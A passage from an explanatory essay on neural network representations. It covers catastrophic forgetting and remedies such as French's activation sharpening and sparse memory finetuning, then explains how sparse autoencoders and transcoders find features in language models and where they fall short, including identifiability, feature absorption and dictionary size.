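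The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for A and 0 for B, so the network can store both patterns. It converges on these weights if training alternates between A and B. Relearning B after A lowers the output for A by only 0.13 in the second round and 0.05 in the third. The first drop was large because training on A had stopped.

### Catastrophic interference and French's remedy

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that new learning could erase earlier learning almost completely in networks with hidden layers. French recounts their best-known experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). They trained a network on 17 addition facts involving the number 1 until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it only on 17 facts involving the number 2. Accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five trials, 1% after ten, and zero by 15. People forget more gradually.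 In a 1959 experiment, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then lost those pairs bit by bit as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), the psychologist Robert French had already attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap between hidden patterns and proposed a remedy. He measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activities at each unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

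French's remedy, activation sharpening, reduces this overlap during training. For each input, the algorithm moves the activity of the most active hidden unit or units a fifth of the way towards 1, and that of all the others a fifth of the way towards 0. With one sharpened unit, activities of 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.76 and 0.32. The algorithm then adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to make these changes last. Weights attached to a nearly inactive unit change very little, so a new sharpened pattern mostly disturbs old patterns that share its few active units.

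French tested this on a network with eight hidden units, which learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. The average was 330 cycles without sharpening, 81 with one sharpened unit and 53 with two, but 175 with three and 326 with four. Two may have worked best because eight units can form only eight patterns with one strongly active unit, which is too few for eleven associations. They can form 28 patterns with two. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives enough distinct patterns.

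When French first tested the old association, the network got it badly wrong, so these numbers measure how easily the network recovered a memory rather than whether it kept one. French also expected that reducing overlap would weaken generalization, because a look-up table has no overlap and never forgets but cannot generalize. His 1999 review reports later work in which networks with sparse codes did generalize less well and were also worse at telling inputs apart.

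### Why not remove the overlap?

Hinton and colleagues had pointed out in 1986 that patterns at right angles to each other would prevent interference altogether, but would also prevent generalization. In the two-pattern example, training on A alone produces an output of 0.6 for B. That output is a useful start if B should produce 1, but if B should produce 0, it is an error, and correcting it damages the response to A.

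They also described how a network could learn where to stop generalizing. Suppose the pattern for each ape has one part common to all apes and another part of its own. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it links the fact to both parts. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the link from the common part weakens, and the fact ends up linked to the part specific to chimpanzees. But weakening the common link also weakens the answer for chimpanzees, so the network has to keep training on chimpanzees while it learns about the other apes.

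In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly based a theory of memory, the complementary learning systems account, on this need for mixed practice. They proposed that the neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which lets it extract what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus uses sparse patterns that overlap little, an idea that Bowers and colleagues trace to David Marr's work in 1971. The hippocampus learns quickly, so it can store an event at once and reactivate it later, letting the neocortex learn about the event gradually, mixed with other experiences.

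In their simulations, a network that had already learned facts about plants and animals was taught that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When it was trained only on the penguin facts, it learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When the penguin facts were mixed in with the old ones, it learned them slowly and its earlier learning was hardly disturbed.

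Bowers and colleagues object to the assumption that the neocortex needs distributed codes to generalize. One model of reading aloud has local units for letters and their sounds, and it can still pronounce invented words such as "blap". The objection is fair, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The model can read "blap" because the word shares letter units with familiar words. The code is local for letters and distributed for words, so changing the weights from one letter unit would affect every word containing that letter.

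### Large models still forget

We might expect less interference in large language models, because they start from very broad training. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which interference disappeared if a network had first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain. New examples then resembled old ones and needed similar treatment.

The amount of forgetting varies between models. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, trained two language models on eight tasks in turn, including financial sentiment, arithmetic and code completion. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. With no protection against forgetting, Google's Gemma-2 9B kept an average of 69% of the score it had reached on each task just after learning it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept 92%.

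In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy similar to French's. They replaced one MLP block in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model makes four parallel lookups, reads the 32 best-matching slots in each, and combines their contents. During fine-tuning, they changed only the 500 slots that the model used most for the current batch, relative to how widely it used them for ordinary pretraining text.

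The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then measured the change in its score on Natural Questions, a separate test of factual knowledge. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning of an ordinary model, by 71% after LoRA, and by 11% after the sparse updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse updates as with the other methods. The sparse method used a different optimizer from the other two, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

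Reading few slots was not enough by itself to limit forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch had read, the model learned about as much but forgot more, probably because some slots help with syntax or other general tasks. Each fact also involved many slots. Typically 100 to 500 were active both for all the paraphrases of a fact and for the question about it. For the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, 169 slots were shared in this way, and updating 25 slots was enough for a correct answer. This is a sparse distributed code, much like the "semi-distributed" ones French wanted.

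In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP blocks in an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with such tables. Sparse updates again damaged the model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning did. But the fully fine-tuned model also learned little of the new material, so full fine-tuning may have been a weak baseline. The researchers also compared two rules for choosing slots. The better rule depended on the dataset being learned, so it is not yet clear how to find the slots that can safely change.

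### Following features through training

These experiments measure how much a model forgets, but not what happens to its features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish several ways a model can forget a feature. The feature's direction can rotate towards another feature's, which increases crosstalk, or its vector can shrink, which they call fading. The feature can also move to a new direction intact while later layers still read the old one. Retraining those layers can then restore performance.

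They first analysed a small model in which training adjusts the feature vectors directly. If a new task never activates the old task's features, its errors don't change their vectors. The damage is greatest when the tasks share features but need them for conflicting answers. The two-pattern example is similar, in that learning one pattern doesn't disturb the other if they have no overlap, and disturbs it little if they are very similar and need the same output.

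Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several versions of a model and gives each feature a separate direction in each version. The features that mattered most for an early task kept about the same overlap with others, but their vectors shrank as the model learned later tasks. The researchers also rebuilt the old classifiers to use the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped with the others, so most of the lost accuracy seems to have come from the shrinking vectors. They regard these results as preliminary, since the experiment was small and a different crosscoder might find different features.

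Dictionary features can also help to limit forgetting. A standard defence, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. Ning and colleagues instead penalized changes to the SAE features that the current task does not use. On the eight tasks, Gemma's average final score was 0.539 with this method, 0.524 with EWC and 0.379 with no protection. The advantage over EWC was within the variation between training runs, though the method also scored higher than EWC on Llama and on a set of biomedical tasks. A method that adds separate weights for each task did better in all three comparisons, scoring 0.627 on Gemma, but it has to store more weights with every new task.

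*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) uses an SAE to choose which directions of change in image models' activations to penalize. For each stored example, the method finds the directions in which a small change in the activation vector would most alter the SAE's feature activations. Combining this penalty with practice on old examples raised accuracy by 12.15, 4.79 and 3.22 percentage points over the best standard method on three benchmarks, though it also stored more data. Results were mixed for networks without pretraining. The main experiments used dictionaries with fewer features than the layer had dimensions, and larger dictionaries did about as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on splitting the activity into many monosemantic features.

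### Separate features, shared weights

Changes to the weights that feed a layer can disturb its code even when that code is perfectly local. For example, patterns A and B from earlier, with their overlap of 0.6, could feed two units. Unit 1 has weights (1, −0.75), so it outputs 1 for A and 0 for B. Unit 2 has weights (0, 1.25), so it outputs 0 for A and 1 for B. Each unit is monosemantic, and the two features are at right angles.

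If we now train unit 2 to respond twice as strongly to B, the learning rule adds B to its weights, which become (0.6, 2.05). Unit 2 then outputs 2 for B, but also 0.6 for A. We could not have predicted this from the two units' original outputs, because the patterns for A and B overlap in the layer below. Separating the patterns in a layer, as French's sharpening does, protects the weights that lead out of that layer but not the weights that lead into it. An SAE dictionary describes the activity of a layer, so we cannot predict from a monosemantic dictionary alone that an edit to one feature will leave the others unchanged.

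Masip and colleagues found that depth had a similar effect. With one layer of adjustable feature vectors, tasks that used entirely different features hardly disturbed each other. When the researchers added more layers in front, the features depended on several sets of shared weights, and some forgetting appeared even between those tasks.

Ning and colleagues measured how much features share neurons in Gemma. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activity, and they expressed these directions in terms of SAE features. The median neuron involved between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. They then took the neurons most important for one task and calculated how much of each feature's direction lay in the span of those neurons' directions. For another task's features, this share was 91% as large as for the task's own features on the eight varied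 tasks, and 96% as large on the biomedical ones. Protecting those neurons would therefore restrict both tasks almost equally. When they repeated the calculation for protected SAE features instead of neurons, the figures fell to 43% and 61%, so protecting one task's features would still restrict the other's.

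## How a sparse dictionary turns patterns into single features

Ning and colleagues could protect a feature because an SAE had already found its direction and measured its activation on every input. An SAE learns these directions from a large collection of activation vectors by fitting a dictionary that can rebuild each vector from only a few entries. The method grew out of research on vision.

### From photographs to language models

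Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a short edge at one place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, investigated whether a sparse code for natural scenes would produce the same selectivity. They described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns of light and dark, called basis functions. For each patch, their algorithm looks for weights *a*<sub>i</sub> that minimize

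squared error + *λ*[*S*(*a*<sub>1</sub>/*σ*) + *S*(*a*<sub>2</sub>/*σ*) + …].

The squared error measures the difference between the patch and the weighted sum, *λ* sets how much sparseness counts, and *σ* is a scaling constant. One choice for *S*(*x*) is log(1 + *x*<sup>2</sup>), which gives a lower total penalty when activity is concentrated in one weight. If *σ* is 1, the penalty is 1.39 for weights of 1 and 1 but 1.10 for weights of 1.41 and 0, although the two vectors have the same length. The algorithm then adjusts the basis functions to lower the same total, averaged over many patches.

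Olshausen and Field ran this algorithm with 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly every basis function became a small edge at a particular angle, much like the edges that cortical neurons respond to. Principal components analysis, which looks for patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation as possible, produced patterns spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components even when they were not at right angles. Nobody can run that test on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

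The method also works with an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than the input has dimensions. Many different sets of weights then give exactly the same patch, and the sparseness term determines which set is used. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines this case in more detail.

Language researchers later applied sparse coding to word vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which people tried to find the intruder in a list of otherwise related words. They found it 57% of the time when the lists came from the original vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes. By 2021, others had applied sparse coding to the layers of BERT.

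Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for every vector, which is slow on billions of vectors. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through one layer of units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the SAE partly for its speed and partly because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating features.

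### The algorithm

Training starts with running the language model on a large amount of text and saving the activation vector *x* of one layer at each token. Let the layer have *n* units and the dictionary *m* features, where *m* is usually several times larger than *n*. The encoder computes one number for each feature, its pre-activation, as a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a bias:

*p* = *W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>.

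A nonlinear function then sets most of these numbers to zero, which leaves the feature activations *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>m</sub>. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features:

*x̂* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>m</sub>*d*<sub>m</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the directions and the biases to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. The three most common kinds of SAE differ in how they keep the activations sparse, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*.

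| Kind of SAE | Activation of feature *i* | Penalty added to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *p*<sub>i</sub> if positive, otherwise 0 | *λ* times the sum of the activations |
| TopK | *p*<sub>i</sub> if positive and among the *k* largest, otherwise 0 | none |
| JumpReLU | *p*<sub>i</sub> if above a learned threshold *θ*<sub>i</sub>, otherwise 0 | *λ* times the number of active features |

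Training usually keeps every direction at length one. Otherwise, an L1 SAE could lower its penalty by halving its activations and doubling the directions' lengths. Some features stop responding to any input during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these "dead" features to match vectors that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly.

### Two units, three features

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions: *d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1) and *d*<sub>3</sub> = (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). Each row below rebuilds it exactly.

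| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The squared error is zero in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. The last row has both the fewest active features and the smallest sum, so every kind of SAE favours it. That row represents a pattern over two units as a single number, the activation of feature 3.

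The encoder still has to find this answer in one pass. If its weights for each feature equal the feature's direction and it has no biases, the pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The first two are crosstalk from feature 3. A plain ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct vector. A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 or a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 1.8 keeps only the 2 and rebuilds the vector exactly.

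An L1 SAE can remove the crosstalk with negative biases, but a bias of −1.6 also lowers the activation of feature 3 from 2 to 0.4. Training can compensate with larger encoder weights, though not equally well at every activation strength. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If only feature 3 is active and *λ* is 0.4, the total is (2 − *f*<sub>3</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + 0.4*f*<sub>3</sub>, which is lowest when *f*<sub>3</sub> is 1.8. TopK and JumpReLU largely avoid this shrinkage because they don't penalise a feature for being strongly active.

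### A layer of 512 neurons

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose neurons would be monosemantic from the start. In some of these models, only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out feature superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even though the code could not be sparser.

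Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training. They trained L1 SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

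One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic if one sees only their strongest responses, so Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activity, divided into intervals. A score above 8 meant roughly that the examples were quite interpretable. The median was 12 for intervals of features and 0 for intervals of neurons, for which Jermyn typically could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Features also did better in a larger automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, and a language model used the description to predict which tokens the feature or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

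One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where another feature in the dictionary responds instead. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

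No single neuron matches the feature. Its direction gives 27 neurons a weight of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Examining the neurons one by one would therefore have missed the feature. It does not seem to be an accident of one training run, because a dictionary for a second model, trained from different starting weights, contained a feature whose activity correlated with the first feature's at 0.91.

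Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To test the dictionary as a whole, they replaced the MLP's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They also trained a dictionary on a model with randomly shuffled weights. That dictionary had many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. The richer features of the trained model therefore cannot come from the statistics of the text alone.

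### From layers to computations

In 2024 researchers applied SAEs to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Klindt and colleagues report that the dictionaries of that year reached tens of millions of features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers would not have to train their own.

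An SAE describes the activity at one point in a network but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a similar small network that imitates an MLP block. It receives the block's input *x* and learns to predict the block's output *y*, again as a sum of a few directions:

*ŷ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*σ*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>) + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Here *σ* is one of the sparsifying functions described above. Each feature now has an encoder pattern that shows what activates it and a decoder direction that shows what it adds to the residual stream. This makes it easier to trace a circuit. Suppose feature *i* of an early transcoder has activation *f*<sub>i</sub> and direction *d*<sub>i</sub>, and feature *j* of a later one has encoder weights *e*<sub>j</sub>. Apart from normalization, the amount that feature *i* adds to the pre-activation of feature *j* directly through the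 residual stream is

*f*<sub>i</sub>(*d*<sub>i</sub> · *e*<sub>j</sub>).

Contributions that pass through attention are also multiples of *f*<sub>i</sub> if one holds the attention patterns fixed. Part of what an MLP does is often close to a weighted sum, so a "skip" transcoder adds a term *W*<sub>skip</sub>*x* for that part and uses the features to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved the predictions.

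One feature can also be spread over several layers, and separate dictionaries would then list it several times. A cross-layer transcoder approximates all the MLP blocks together, and a feature that reads from one layer can add to the outputs of that layer and later ones. In McDougall and colleagues' comparison, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction. However, their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

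Their collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs and transcoders for all five models but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed measure of a good dictionary. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority and is now more interested in using dictionaries to analyse circuits and debug strange behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE.

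*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a newer open collection from the Qwen developers, contains TopK SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 features, 16 or 64 times the number of dimensions in the layer, and each vector activates at most 50 or 100 of them. The developers use the features, for example, to find training data and to reduce unwanted switches between languages.

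### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the network stores its features as the method assumes. One assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which fails for the days of the week in some language models because these models represent the days as a circle in two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues show that each kind of SAE also makes its own assumptions about geometry. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate the vectors that contain a concept from all the others. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of features for every vector, however complex the vector is.

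The method also assumes that the true description is the sparse one. In the example with two units, the network might really have activated feature 1 at 1.2 and feature 2 at 1.6, but the SAE would still use feature 3 alone and reconstruct the pattern perfectly. McDougall and colleagues cite toy models in which SAEs make this kind of mistake, combining independent features into one entry to make the code sparser.

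If the assumptions hold, one can work out whether the data determine the dictionary, a property called identifiability. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general result. Suppose every vector is *Dz*, where *D* is the matrix of true directions and *z* is a code with at most *k* active features. The main condition is that no two such codes produce the same vector. Given enough varied examples, any method that rebuilds all of them exactly with at most *k* features each must then find the true directions and activations, except for the order and scale of the features.

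For this condition to hold, any 2*k* directions must be independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The layer therefore needs at least 2*k* units. The three directions in the example satisfy the condition for *k* = 1, because no two of them lie along the same line. They fail for *k* = 2, because the vector (1, 1) equals both *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> and 0.25*d*<sub>1</sub> + 1.25*d*<sub>3</sub>. Even someone who knew the dictionary could not tell which two features were active.

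The theorem's guarantee can require a very large number of examples. One version needs *k* + 1 random examples of every possible combination of *k* features. That is 646,800 examples for 100 features with three active at once, and about 10<sup>98</sup> for 4,096 features with 40 active, far more than any model will ever process. A smaller sample may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a later identifiability result that covers layers with more features than dimensions, even when the number of features is unknown. It identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data.

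These theorems concern the best possible solution, which an SAE may not find. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty. They proved that it recovers the true features when these are so rare that two are almost never active together, but not in general, because features can cancel each other as in the toy model of superposition. In one of their examples, the second and third features have opposite directions, and true strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. No other sparse method would do better, because the two features largely cancel before the SAE receives the vector.

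Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for conditions that researchers can check in a trained SAE. They compare the squared length of a code with the squared length of the vector it produces:

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖<sup>2</sup> ≤ ‖*Dz*‖<sup>2</sup> ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖<sup>2</sup>.

A small *δ* means the directions in use are nearly at right angles, so a large change in the code always causes a large change in the vector. In the two-unit example, replacing one unit of feature 2 with one unit of feature 3 changes the code by a squared length of 2 but the vector by only 0.4, so *δ* is at least 0.8. A small reconstruction error could easily hide such a swap. Classical theory requires the inequality for every possible combination of features, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for the combined set of features that each pair of inputs in the data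 activates.

They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition and rebuild the data well will have nearly the same dictionaries and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. The data must also be varied enough that, for example, no two features always occur together. The theorem does not show that people can understand the features or that the network uses them.

Nelson and colleagues tested this by training several SAEs on the same artificial data, which had 768 dimensions and 4,096 random directions. They matched the SAEs' features and measured how similar the directions were and how far the sets of active features overlapped. Ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.61 and an overlap of 11%, partly because the artificial features could be negative and TopK activations cannot. Allowing negative activations raised the similarity to 0.94 but the overlap only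 to 49%. When a slower search chose the active features from the same dictionaries, the overlap was 91%, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the one-pass encoder. With an encoder that corrects its output over five steps, and a penalty on overlapping directions, both measures exceeded 99%.

The improvement did not carry over to a real language model. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the five-step version rebuilt the activation vectors more accurately than ordinary TopK SAEs, but its runs were slightly less consistent with one another. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, since the encoder is capable of a good one.

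## Whether dictionary features are local codes in a learned set of axes

A sparse dictionary turns a pattern over many units into one number, the activation of a single feature. This looks like a local code with features in place of units, but a localist would require each feature to meet four conditions. It must have one meaning, respond whenever the thing it stands for is present, play a part in the network's own processing, and belong to a fixed inventory that stays the same whoever examines the network. Page and Bowers did not need to argue for the last two conditions, because every unit in a network meets them automatically. Neurons in deep networks often fail the first condition. Dictionary features do better on it, and most doubts about them concern the other three.

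### One label each, many active at once

Thorpe objected that in a distributed code, nobody can interpret one unit without knowing the state of the others. But researchers label dictionary features one at a time, as they did with the Arabic feature, and the labels often predict fairly well when a feature will be active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 64 features active for each token. The features are therefore also selective, with the average one responding to about 0.4% of tokens.

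The same numbers also form a distributed code, since each token is a pattern over 64 features and each feature takes part in the patterns for many other tokens. The letter layer in the model of reading was likewise local for letters and distributed for words. A localist can accept this, because Page's definition allows distributed representations in the same model, but it narrows the localist claim. At best, a dictionary is a local code for the properties that have their own entries, and a sparse distributed code for the words, people and situations that have those properties.

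A dictionary is also not strictly a set of axes, because it has more entries than the layer has dimensions. On true axes, each vector has exactly one list of coordinates, so a researcher who sets a coordinate to some value will read the same value back. This fails in the earlier dictionary, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), when the encoder keeps only the largest activation. If a researcher sets feature 1 to 0.6 and feature 2 to 0.8, the decoder produces (0.6, 0.8), which the encoder reads as feature 3 at strength 1, with the other two inactive. The few features active on any one input are usually linearly independent and can serve as axes, but the set of active features changes from input to input.

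### A gap at "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether features respond whenever they should, using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors. For each letter, they found the dictionary feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

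No dictionary had letter features as accurate as the probes. Letter features in dictionaries with few active features per token were usually right when active but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active features, they missed fewer words but were also active for wrong ones.

One of the better features responds to words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. Yet it is inactive for "short". A different feature responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", and its direction has a small component along the probe's direction for S. That component is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the vector. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. When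 they first took the S component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature had no significant effect. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to represent this was inactive.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and a simple example shows why it happens. Suppose "starts with S" and everything else specific to "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, and the vector for "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs two active features, with activations that add up to 2. A dictionary with a single entry along the sum needs one active feature, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours the single entry.

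Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered them all. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE learned one entry for feature 0 that switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and another for the sum of the two. The layer had far more dimensions than features, so absorption does not depend on crosstalk. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

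A feature that misses some instances of its property is a worse problem for a localist than a unit that responds weakly to related things. Page's great-aunt cell could respond to a grandmother and still identify the great-aunt. But if a feature for words that start with S is inactive for an arbitrary S-word, its inactivity doesn't show that a word lacks the property.

Newer designs try to prevent this by building the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), general features have more specific ones as children, and a child can be active only if its parent is, so a "short" feature placed under "starts with S" could no longer replace its parent. Training also rewards the general features for rebuilding the vector as well as they can before the specific ones add detail.

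Cao and colleagues added the second requirement because co-occurrence alone links unrelated features. In one dictionary, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so politics counted as a subcategory of time under the usual test. Their SAEs matched or beat earlier designs on absorption and splitting. The method is limited, though, because each feature in a tree has only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes length, but the tree can directly protect only one of these general features.

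### Larger dictionaries, different features

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, and that number affects which features appear. In one of the Gemma dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a small l. Researchers call this feature splitting. By itself, it is no worse than having units for both toast and particular kinds of toast, since each new feature still has a clear meaning.

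In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of units that is canonical as well as clear in meaning. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2, and five of those dictionaries appear here.

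| Features in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Share of features active | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 1.14 |

To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from one dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it had added information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already contained something similar, which was now counted twice. They could predict the outcome fairly well from the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

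In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary's error was therefore partly due to missing features, not only to overly coarse ones.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are often less atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's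 parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions, so they may miss something specific to each of many features.

Sparsity again explains much of this. For three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have six entries and activate two for a blue square, or have nine entries and activate one. A sparsity penalty favours nine if the dictionary has room for them. In Thorpe's terms, the dictionary then moves from a semi-local code towards a fully local one, and loses the shared "blue" entry that made composition useful. Some of these combined entries may be needed for binding, but an SAE will tend to learn "blue square" even if the layer merely adds "blue" to "square".

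Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, so they haven't ruled out that another method could find canonical units. They advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. That is sensible if the dictionary is a tool, but in recommending it they concede that the set of features is not fixed.

### Different starting weights, different features

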